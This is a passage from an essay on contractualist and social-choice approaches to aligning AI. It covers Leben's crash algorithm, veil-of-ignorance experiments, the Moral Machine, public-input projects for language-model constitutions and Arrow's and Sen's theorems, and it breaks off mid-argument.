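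Rawls and Scanlon avoid this problem by not claiming that anyone agreed. Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday if anyone had asked, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. On Wednesday, nobody can force you to sell it for $100 on the grounds that you would have agreed on Monday. The usual reply, which is also how Dworkin makes sense of Rawls, is that people have a reason to comply with a rule because it is fair, not because they would have agreed to it. If they would accept the rule when none of them could tilt it in their own favour, that is a sign that it is fair.

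I think of this reply as sound but expensive.

Hypothetical agreement explains why a scoring rule might be good, but not why a given lender may impose it. A company can work out on its own what people would agree to and announce the result, without giving the people it scores any more say than they had before.

Consent and bargaining are weaker bases for the contract when one side has no good alternative. BuzzFeed could avoid Facebook's 2018 formula only by giving up readers, and Eric Loomis couldn't choose a court that didn't use COMPAS. Under a standard solution to bargaining problems, from the mathematician John Nash, having a worse alternative means getting worse terms. The solution selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measuring each gain from what that side would have with no deal. Suppose a platform and a user can create ten units of value together. If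 both would otherwise have nothing, they get five each. If the platform could get six units without this user, it gets eight and the user gets two. The user still rationally accepts, because two is better than nothing.

Gauthier ruled out bargaining advantages that one side gained by making the other worse off. His rule might exclude the advantage of a platform that sabotaged its rivals, but not that of a platform everybody uses because everybody else does. For systems that people can't leave, having a say in how they run is a better test of consent than being free to leave. Few people leave their country over a bad law. Rahwan takes as his model the citizen who can replace the people in charge, a power that Facebook's users don't have over its chief executive.

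Social contract theories were meant to justify states, but many of the algorithms that Rahwan calls "sovereigns" belong to firms. Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether that structure includes private corporations. Some philosophers limit it to institutions that can legally coerce people, while others include any institution that affects people's lives deeply enough. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, sided with the broader view in a 2022 article for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He concluded that AI systems that affect people this deeply must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

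The broader view fits the lender better, since a refusal of credit can do as much damage as a fine, whoever owns the bank. But that view concerns what firms owe people, and meeting those duties doesn't give a firm a right to govern anyone.

### Leben's rule for unavoidable crashes

Hypothetical agreement appeals to engineers because a program can try to calculate it. Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed a method in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). A car that cannot avoid hitting someone would estimate each person's chance of survival under each possible action. It would then choose the action that a self-interested person would accept without knowing which of those people they were. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that such a person would use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

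John Danaher's summary of the proposal, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), uses the example of a car carrying one passenger toward four pedestrians. The car can slow down, which will probably kill the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall, which will probably kill the passenger.

| | Slow down | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of survival | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Each pedestrian's chance of survival | 0.05 | 0.99 |
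| Lowest chance | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected survivors out of five | 1.19 | 3.97 |

Under maximin, the car slows down and hits the pedestrians, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if it does and 0.01 if it swerves. A rule that maximised total survival would make it swerve, saving almost three more people on average. Maximin would give the same result with forty pedestrians, but tiny changes in the estimates can reverse it. If the passenger's chance of surviving the wall were 0.05 and the pedestrians' chance of surviving the car were 0.01, the car would swerve.

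If the lowest chances are equal under both actions, Leben has the car compare the next lowest, and so on. If every comparison is a tie, the car chooses at random.

Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, rejects the rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He accepts that survival is the kind of good that Rawls had in mind, one that people want whatever else they want. But a chance of survival is a gamble on that good, so people behind the veil would be choosing between gambles. Keeling relies on a standard axiom that if someone prefers a good life to a modest one, and a modest life to death, then some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for the good life. People accept such risks whenever they drive to a restaurant, but maximin forbids them however small they are.

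The table illustrates how much this matters. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 79% chance of living if the car swerved and a 24% chance if it slowed down. Rawls wanted people behind the veil to disregard such odds because they would have no basis for estimating them when choosing principles for a whole society. In a crash with one passenger and four pedestrians, they can work out their odds of being in each position by counting the people involved.

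The answer would also change if the car knew exactly who would live. Both actions would then leave someone with no chance of survival. In the usual version of Leben's tie-break, the doomed passenger would cancel out one doomed pedestrian, and the car would swerve because the other three would otherwise die too. The pedestrians in the table therefore die because of a four-percentage-point difference between two very small chances.

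According to Danaher, Leben replies that the result would look less strange to people who didn't know who they would be, and that any rule applied consistently will sometimes give strange results. The second point is fair, but the result should look stranger to such people, because not knowing who they would be gives them a reason to prefer 79% to 24%. Another worry is that Leben's rule rewards people for being vulnerable, which might discourage them from protecting themselves. He answers this one better, by pointing out that these crashes are so rare that precautions would still be worthwhile.

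*Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post, argues that applying maximin to each algorithm separately doesn't produce Rawlsian justice overall. For example, the passenger with the worst odds in a crash may be one of the richest people in the city, and the pedestrians may be walking because they can't afford a car.

### Experiments behind a veil of ignorance

Researchers can test part of the argument by asking real people to choose without knowing their position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants and analysed data from 2,101 of them. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus, some from dense fields and others from sparse ones. The other three members were bots, but in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

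Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could help the players with the worst fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. One group knew their own field when they chose, while the other group, behind the veil, found out afterwards.

The researchers then gave everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their principle but would now be worse off under it. An odds ratio of 2.6 in the table means the odds were 2.6 times as high for people behind the veil.

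| Study | Participants | What changed | Odds ratio: choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio: keeping a principle against one's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference | No significant difference |

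The first study's ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger studies are a better guide. In study 2, 66% of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle when it would put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. The veil had no similar effect on the other principle, which 29% and 33% kept, respectively. It seems to strengthen people's commitment to helping the worst-off specifically, rather than to whichever principle they chose.

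The results are mixed for Leben. People behind the veil did tend to favour the worst-off, but apparently not out of self-interest. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk and 2.5% or less for their politics. People gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons.

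The experiments support using a veil as a practical way to make people choose less selfishly, but they give much weaker support to any particular principle. Participants had only two options, although earlier experiments had found support for mixed principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. The bonus was at most £1.50, so the stakes were far lower than in decisions about prison sentences or car crashes. The fifth study also suggests that the effect depends on how the principles are described, which gives power to whoever describes them.

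Each participant also chose alone, without having to reach an agreement with anyone. Members of the team, writing in Nautilus, called the work a proof of concept for gathering people's considered views. A person who lost out under a principle chosen this way would have some evidence that it was fair, but would not have consented to it.

### Contractualism in recent alignment research

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), use this idea to criticize two common goals for AI systems, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless." They argue that both goals give too little guidance when a system affects many parties, and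 don't adequately address the need to justify the system to those parties. A chatbot that helps a landlord write an eviction letter, for example, also affects the tenant. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process instead.

AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract, proposes that a fair process respect people's claims in proportion to their strength, and it argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. A weighted lottery, for instance, would give a weaker claim a smaller chance instead of none.

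In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that stakeholders negotiate norms for each AI system's social role, and that the system be aligned with those norms instead of with people's combined preferences. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and assistants would respect their users' values without harming other people. They point out that training on human feedback already works partly like this, because the people comparing answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

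The difference matters when a majority wants something at a minority's expense. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, so counting their preferences would favour it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders could have a veto because, in Scanlon's terms, they could reasonably reject the majority's preference.

They expect people to agree on limits more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome, and they offer several answers for when agreement fails. If a system barely affects outsiders, each group can run its own. If it does, the parties may still agree on minimum safety standards to avoid the worst results. A system can also follow norms that people would have agreed to. The first answer is convincing for a writing assistant but doesn't help with COMPAS, because a court can't apply a different fairness standard to each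 defendant. The last relies on hypothetical agreement, so Dworkin's objection applies again.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, develop that last answer. Their ideal is an agreement among everyone affected, but they accept that it usually costs too much to obtain. A system should therefore choose among cheaper approximations according to the stakes and how unusual the case is. These include:

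- **Virtual bargaining:** the system models each person's interests and simulates a negotiation between them.
- **Universalisation:** it imagines what would happen if everyone followed the proposed rule.
- **Stored weights:** it uses weights settled in advance for each person's welfare and looks for the best total.
- **Precedents:** it copies the judgement from the most similar earlier case.
- **Stored rules:** it applies a rule that earlier bargaining produced.

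Actual bargaining, for example in a legislature or a citizens' assembly, remains the option for new situations with many parties. Levine and colleagues use the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. to show why moving between methods is useful. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that treats the ban as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement can allow an exception.

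They formalise the choice of method using Nash's solution. The system should pick the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method)

The formula counts the resources used for computing, storing rules and asking people for information. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if what the system learns improves the deal enough to outweigh the resources used. This comparison requires a common unit for people's gains and computing time, which is hard to find. The formula is also better suited to situations where everyone can gain. In Leben's crash somebody has to lose, so people could strike such a bargain only in advance, over the rule for all cars.

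Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, half easy and half hard. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. One example is whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Models told to follow rules used little computing but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but used the most computing. Models told to choose a method first were highly accurate and used an intermediate amount of computing.

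However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases they counted as correct the answer a simulated bargain should reach. The test therefore measures whether models can carry out the method, not whether real people would accept the results. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that simulations by current language models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It also cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a decision in one's own head and justifying it to the people affected, who can respond.

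Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose a version centred on impartial deliberation. That could help with unequal bargaining power, since the platform in the earlier example would no longer get eight units out of ten just because it could manage without the user. But the party and the protected file would still differ, because the neighbours actually agreed to the noise, while the collaborator only would have agreed, like the owner of Dworkin's painting. Presumed consent is easiest to defend when the absent person clearly benefits and nobody can reach them, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient. It is much harder to defend when a company could have asked people but didn't because not asking was cheaper.

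## Asking the public what algorithms should do

Asking people what they want needn't cost much, and several research groups and companies have tried it since 2016. But the organisers must first decide whom to ask and what counts as an answer. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) divides the task into three parts. Standing concerns whose values count, measurement concerns how to identify those values, and aggregation concerns how to combine them into a single view that a machine can act on. Impossibility theorems limit aggregation even when everyone answers honestly.

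Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that designers can't keep their own ethics out of a machine by telling it to follow society's. He says that society has no single view, so the result depends on whose views the designers include (standing), how they identify those views (measurement) and how they combine them (aggregation). They have to make those choices before the machine starts learning. Even a vote on whose views to include would require someone to decide first who could vote. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

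### Whose values count, and how to find them out

Baum's main example of standing is a self-driving car that learns how fast to go from the people inside it. In one study he cites, energy use per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming. Passengers in a hurry would teach the car to waste energy, and the people who live with the pollution would have no say. A survey of all adults would still leave out children, and about a quarter of all people are under 15. People who don't exist yet can't answer a survey, so somebody would have to speak for them.

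Letting anyone take part has its own risks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and users quickly taught it to be obscene. Baum later wrote a paper about people who distort a society's combined values to steer an AI system built on them. According to a summary by his institute, GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the extreme methods include changing who is in the society through fertility policy or even genocide.

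Measuring people's values is hard because one person can give several answers. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from how she drives will speed, while a car that asks her how people ought to drive will save energy, and both could be said to follow her values. He also cites a review of 41 studies of people's discount rates, which are roughly the percentage of its value a benefit loses for each year people have to wait for it. The studies found rates from −6%, which means that later is better, to infinity, which means that the future counts for nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

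A designer could choose whichever method gives the better result, but would then be judging "better" by their own ethics. Some theorists would instead use the values people would hold after long reflection. Baum isn't convinced that reflection reliably improves them. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children.

Consulting the public does not make a designer neutral, as Baum shows. Asking people is still worth doing, because a designer who consults nobody gives standing to only one person, the designer.

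### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt so far came from Rahwan's own group. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports results from a website that the group opened in June 2016. The site showed visitors a self-driving car that could stay on course or swerve. Each option killed one group of up to five characters and spared another, and visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. After 13 dilemmas, the site showed them how their choices compared with other people's.

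By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. The site could generate about 26 million different dilemmas. It varied nine features, and the researchers estimated the effect of each one while averaging over the others. The features were:

- whether the characters were humans or pets;
- how many there were;
- their age, sex, fitness and social status;
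- whether they were passengers or pedestrians;
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally;
- whether saving them required the car to swerve.

Users most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In dilemmas that set the young against the old, they spared the young about three-quarters of the time, a difference of 0.49 between the probabilities of sparing each group. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million users filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the six traits it covered, including sex, income and religious belief, reversed any of the nine preferences.

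Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. People in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. People in the Southern cluster, which was mostly Latin America but also included France and some places France has influenced, had a stronger preference for saving the young, women and the fit.

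People in countries with more economic inequality also favoured high-status characters more strongly. A carmaker that adapted its software to local opinion would therefore give poor pedestrians the least protection in the countries where inequality was already greatest.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the country results as a standard for robots controlled by language models, and replaces the choices about fatal crashes with serious but non-fatal ones.

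| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These scores are relative, running from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, among 117 countries. Japan's zero means that it came last, but most Japanese users may still have preferred to save more people. The users were also asked about cars, not robots.

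### Three objections to the Moral Machine

Users chose to take part, and most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. That exception matters here because Rahwan uses the same conflict to explain externalities. Reweighting can't correct for whatever led people to take part, but it's a fair defence of the main findings.

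The dilemmas are also unrealistic. They assume the car can tell with certainty who is a child and who will die, which Awad and colleagues admit no real car can do. They reply that society needs a rule for such cases, however rare. They may be right, but they also point out that cars will more often have to distribute risk than choose who dies, for instance through how much room they leave a cyclist. The Moral Machine has no questions about distributing risk, and people who would save a child from certain death may have no settled view about a slightly higher risk to everyone on a street.

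The deepest objection is that the public's answers can't by themselves show what is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that deriving what is right from facts alone is a fallacy. Users may also have been expressing prejudice, as the result for homeless people suggests. Awad and colleagues, who don't claim that the majority is right, say that policymakers need to know what the public thinks because people won't buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant, and because officials who overrule the public will have to explain why.

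This answers the charge of fallacy, but it also means the survey is only a source of information about public preferences for whoever makes the decision. A fair vote can give the losers a reason to accept a result without proving that the result is right. The Moral Machine's users weren't voting on anything, so their answers don't give anyone that kind of reason.

Different sets of opinions can also produce the same average. If three-quarters of users always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, the young would survive three-quarters of the time. The same would be true if half the users always saved the young and the other half ignored age. In that second society, the half who ignored age might want a law against considering it at all.

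### The German commission's rule

Germany adopted such a rule while the website was still collecting answers. The transport minister appointed the 14 members of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). A former constitutional court judge chaired it. The others included law professors, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

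Under the commission's ninth rule, distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution are "strictly prohibited" when a car can't avoid an accident. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Finally, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. On a natural reading, this protects a bystander from a car that puts its passengers first, so the commission took a position on a question where the Moral Machine's users had only a weak preference.

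The commission was sceptical about programming such choices at all. It wrote in its eighth rule that a real decision between one life and another depends on the situation, and that nobody can standardise it in advance. It also noted that no car yet had enough information to compare the outcomes as one can in textbook cases. That August, the government adopted an action plan based on the report, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

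The commission has the better case on status and fitness. A homeless man has no reason to accept less protection because other people think less of him, and rules against discrimination exist partly to protect unpopular people. Age is less clear. Everyone who grows old has been young, so a rule that favoured children would give each person an advantage when young and a disadvantage when old. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance might well accept that. Awad and colleagues warn that officials who reject any special status for children should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

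The commission had weak standing to speak for the public. It heard from outside experts, but its fourteen members were appointed, and two came from companies that would have to follow the rules.

### WeBuildAI and the food charity

A smaller project gave people more say. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a method for a community to build the algorithm that governs it. They tried it with a charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that hand it out. For each donation, the charity must choose between sparing the volunteer a long drive and helping the neediest organisation, which may be across town.

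Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all took part. Each participant built a computer model of their own views about who should get a donation, and the models voted on their behalf, so participants could influence every delivery without meeting about each one. Building the models also made them weigh distance against need, whereas people who answered Ofqual's consultation on exam grades could endorse its aims without giving anything up.

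Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. They also found that the process was fairer and distributed food better. The process also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had made decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that people trust a system more when they understand how and why it uses data.

Conditions were favourable, however, because the stakeholders were easy to identify and all wanted the food to reach people who needed it. A language model has hundreds of millions of users who want different things, and it affects many people who never use it.

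### Public input on language models

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried to let the public write the principles for a language model. They used a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train the model to prefer answers that follow it.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, sex, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

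To choose among these, they used a score called group-aware consensus. The software sorted participants into groups that voted alike, and found two. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose 98% of one group and 70% of the other like a statement. It scores 0.69, while a statement that 86% of each group likes scores 0.74. If the first group were twice the size of the other, the first statement would have more support overall (89% against 86%), but only the second would get in, because the cut-off was about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is too harsh on the formula, which gives the smaller group something close to a veto. But it is accurate for minorities too small or scattered for the software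 to detect, because they get no such protection.

About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes, and about equally good at language and maths.

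It was also slightly worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share the public's views.

The researchers kept the final say. They wrote the 21 statements that opened the voting, decided which statements were irrelevant, chose the cut-off and reworded the winning statements as instructions. They published their data and code, so others can check these choices. The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't replace Claude's constitution with the public's. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research.

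The constitution gives no guidance on what to do when its principles conflict, which leaves the model to settle the trade-offs, where people disagree most. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure whether the model obeyed the constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. The public can't monitor the contract in the way Rahwan wanted if it can't tell whether a company has kept to the terms.

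OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop tools for consulting the public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey comparing the public's views with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts on sensitive subjects. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

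OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after internal review OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content. Participants had also supported allowing erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI put off a decision on the first and rejected the second. OpenAI said that people had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political persuasion or harm to children. That's a reasonable worry, but OpenAI could have explained those risks to the participants and asked them again. It didn't check its final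 proposals with them either.

In follow-up work with the same prompts, OpenAI asked people to rate criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, which also measures how much they care about each criterion. Participants could write their own criteria but never saw anyone else's, so unlike Polis users, they couldn't discover that they agreed.

The public's formal role had not grown by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among several sources of changes to the spec. Any employee can propose a change, and "cross-functional stakeholders" approve the final text. The stakeholders seem to be departments such as research, product and legal, rather than the people the models affect.

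### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", meaning consultations that make a company look democratic without reducing its power. They distinguish three forms of participation: work, consultation and justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples. People participate through work when a company trains a model on their data without paying them or asking permission, and through consultation when they join a one-off focus group. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a system.

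By this standard, the Moral Machine and both language-model projects were consultations. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation can do harm, because people may tire of giving opinions that change nothing.

The companies have a good answer to part of this criticism. Washing involves pretence, but OpenAI published its data and openly said it had rejected proposals. It would also have been wrong to let these particular groups decide, because consultations this limited should have only a modest influence. The 1,002 Americans were unelected and had not been briefed on the risks, and Claude's users live all over the world.

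But the answer doesn't explain why the consultations stay modest. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of its hierarchy of rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules that matter most. The company also chose the prompts, so participants could not raise subjects it had left out.

People have a share in a decision when they can bring about a result that the organiser doesn't want. WeBuildAI came close, because the participants' models voted on actual deliveries, but OpenAI's survey did not, because its staff could reject anything. Measuring public opinion better doesn't give people this power. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, hopes that AI tools will let institutions consult the public on a scale that was impossible before, but a government or company can ignore the answers however many people give them. Austin (2026), in *AI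 Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, but the result doesn't oblige anyone to pause.

Other proposals from 2026 would give the public actual power. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the technology should advance. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models, and the federal government would buy only from companies that trained their models on one of them. Members would serve for two years, and later councils could amend or replace those choices.

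Frazier's council would meet several of the objections to OpenAI's survey. Its members would have time to learn, and a company that refused to comply with their choice would lose government contracts. But they would choose among constitutions rather than write them, and many of the candidates would come from the AI companies. Members of the public could submit one only with 100,000 signatures. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the training materials, which would give them some influence over what the members come to want. The council would represent only Americans, though its choices would probably shape models that people use everywhere.

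## Why no voting rule turns many people's values into one neutral objective

Frazier's council would have real power over AI models, but its hundred members would still have to turn their separate opinions into one choice. A vote can fail to produce a clear winner even with three voters and three options, so whoever runs it can't always stay neutral by only counting.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a house with a voice assistant and must tell it which value to put first when privacy, safety and convenience conflict.

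| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Privacy | Safety | Convenience |
| Ben | Safety | Convenience | Privacy |
| Chloe | Convenience | Privacy | Safety |

They vote on two values at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer privacy to safety, so privacy wins 2–1. Ana and Ben prefer safety to convenience, so safety wins 2–1. Privacy should therefore beat convenience, but Ben and Chloe prefer convenience to privacy, so convenience wins 2–1. The majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever value the assistant puts first, two of the three housemates would prefer the same alternative.

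A knockout vote would produce a winner, but the order of the rounds would decide which. The value left out of the first round would always win. For example, if privacy meets safety first, privacy wins and then loses to convenience. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner, even if everyone votes honestly. The French mathematician Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

### Arrow's theorem

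In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better. Instead of examining voting rules one by one, he listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules met them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
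- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule for combining the rankings of a finite group meets all five of his conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except social ordering.

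To see why the conditions conflict, we can say that a group controls a pair of options if the collective ranking must follow the group whenever its members agree about that pair. The Pareto condition gives the whole population control of every pair. The other conditions then imply that smaller and smaller groups also have control.

Suppose we split a controlling group into two parts. Everyone in one part ranks the three values as Ana does, everyone in the other part ranks them as Ben does, and everyone outside the group ranks them as Chloe does. The whole group prefers safety to convenience, so the collective ranking must put safety above convenience. If it also puts privacy above convenience, it matches the Anas' preference and overrides everyone else's. If it doesn't, convenience is at least level with privacy, so safety must be above privacy, which matches the Bens' preference and overrides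 everyone else's.

Either way, one part of the group has prevailed on some pair against all opposition. Independence means it will always prevail on that pair, because nothing else in people's rankings can count. Its control also spreads to other pairs. Suppose the Anas can always get privacy ranked above convenience, and everyone ranks convenience above safety. Privacy must come above safety, even if everyone but the Anas disagrees. Repeating this step gives them control of every pair. Repeatedly splitting this smaller group in the same way leaves one person in control of every pair, which the non-dictatorship condition forbids.

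### Dishonest votes and private choices

Arrow's theorem assumes that people report their rankings honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that voters will sometimes have a reason to lie. Their theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner from people's rankings, without using chance, where at least three options can win. Under any such rule except a dictatorship, somebody can in some situation get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

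Suppose nine people vote on how a news feed should sort posts. The option with the most first choices wins, and a tie keeps the current setting, newest first. Four people want newest first and four want friends first. The ninth wants long articles first, with friends first as her second choice. If she votes honestly, the tie keeps newest first, but if she claims to want friends first, her second choice wins 5–4. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that it is harder to manipulate a vote without knowing how others will vote, but warn developers against relying on that ignorance.

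In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between unanimity and personal liberty. His liberty condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options that differ in some private matter. No rule can meet this condition for all possible preferences, always follow unanimous preferences and avoid circular rankings.

Suppose a recommender system can show graphic war footage to Priya, to Leo or to neither, and each of them has the right to decide what appears in their own feed. Leo thinks people should face the news, Priya most of all, so he ranks the options Priya, Leo, neither. Priya would rather nobody saw the footage, but she worries about its effect on Leo, so she ranks them neither, Priya, Leo. Leo's right puts showing it to Leo above showing it to neither, and Priya's right puts showing it to neither above showing it to Priya. But both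 of them prefer showing it to Priya over showing it to Leo, so every option ranks below another.

The paradox arises because Leo and Priya each have views about the other's feed. If the system lets each person decide, Leo sees the footage and Priya doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. It seems reasonable to accept that outcome so that people have a right over their own feeds.

### Mishra's argument against universal alignment

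Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, used the theorems of Arrow and Sen to argue that training on human feedback can't align one AI system with everyone. The argument has five steps:

1. People who compare a chatbot's answers have their own rankings of those answers, and the developer needs a voting rule to combine them.
2. A democratic rule must treat these people equally and meet Arrow's conditions.
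3. No rule can do so, which leaves no uniquely correct rule. Two developers could therefore get different models from people with the same preferences.
4. By Sen's theorem, a rule that respects unanimous preferences can protect the private preferences of at most one person.
5. A democratic procedure therefore can't produce a universally aligned AI system.

Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for particular groups or purposes.

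The first step is sound. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that fitting one reward model to people who disagree already combines their preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it as voting.

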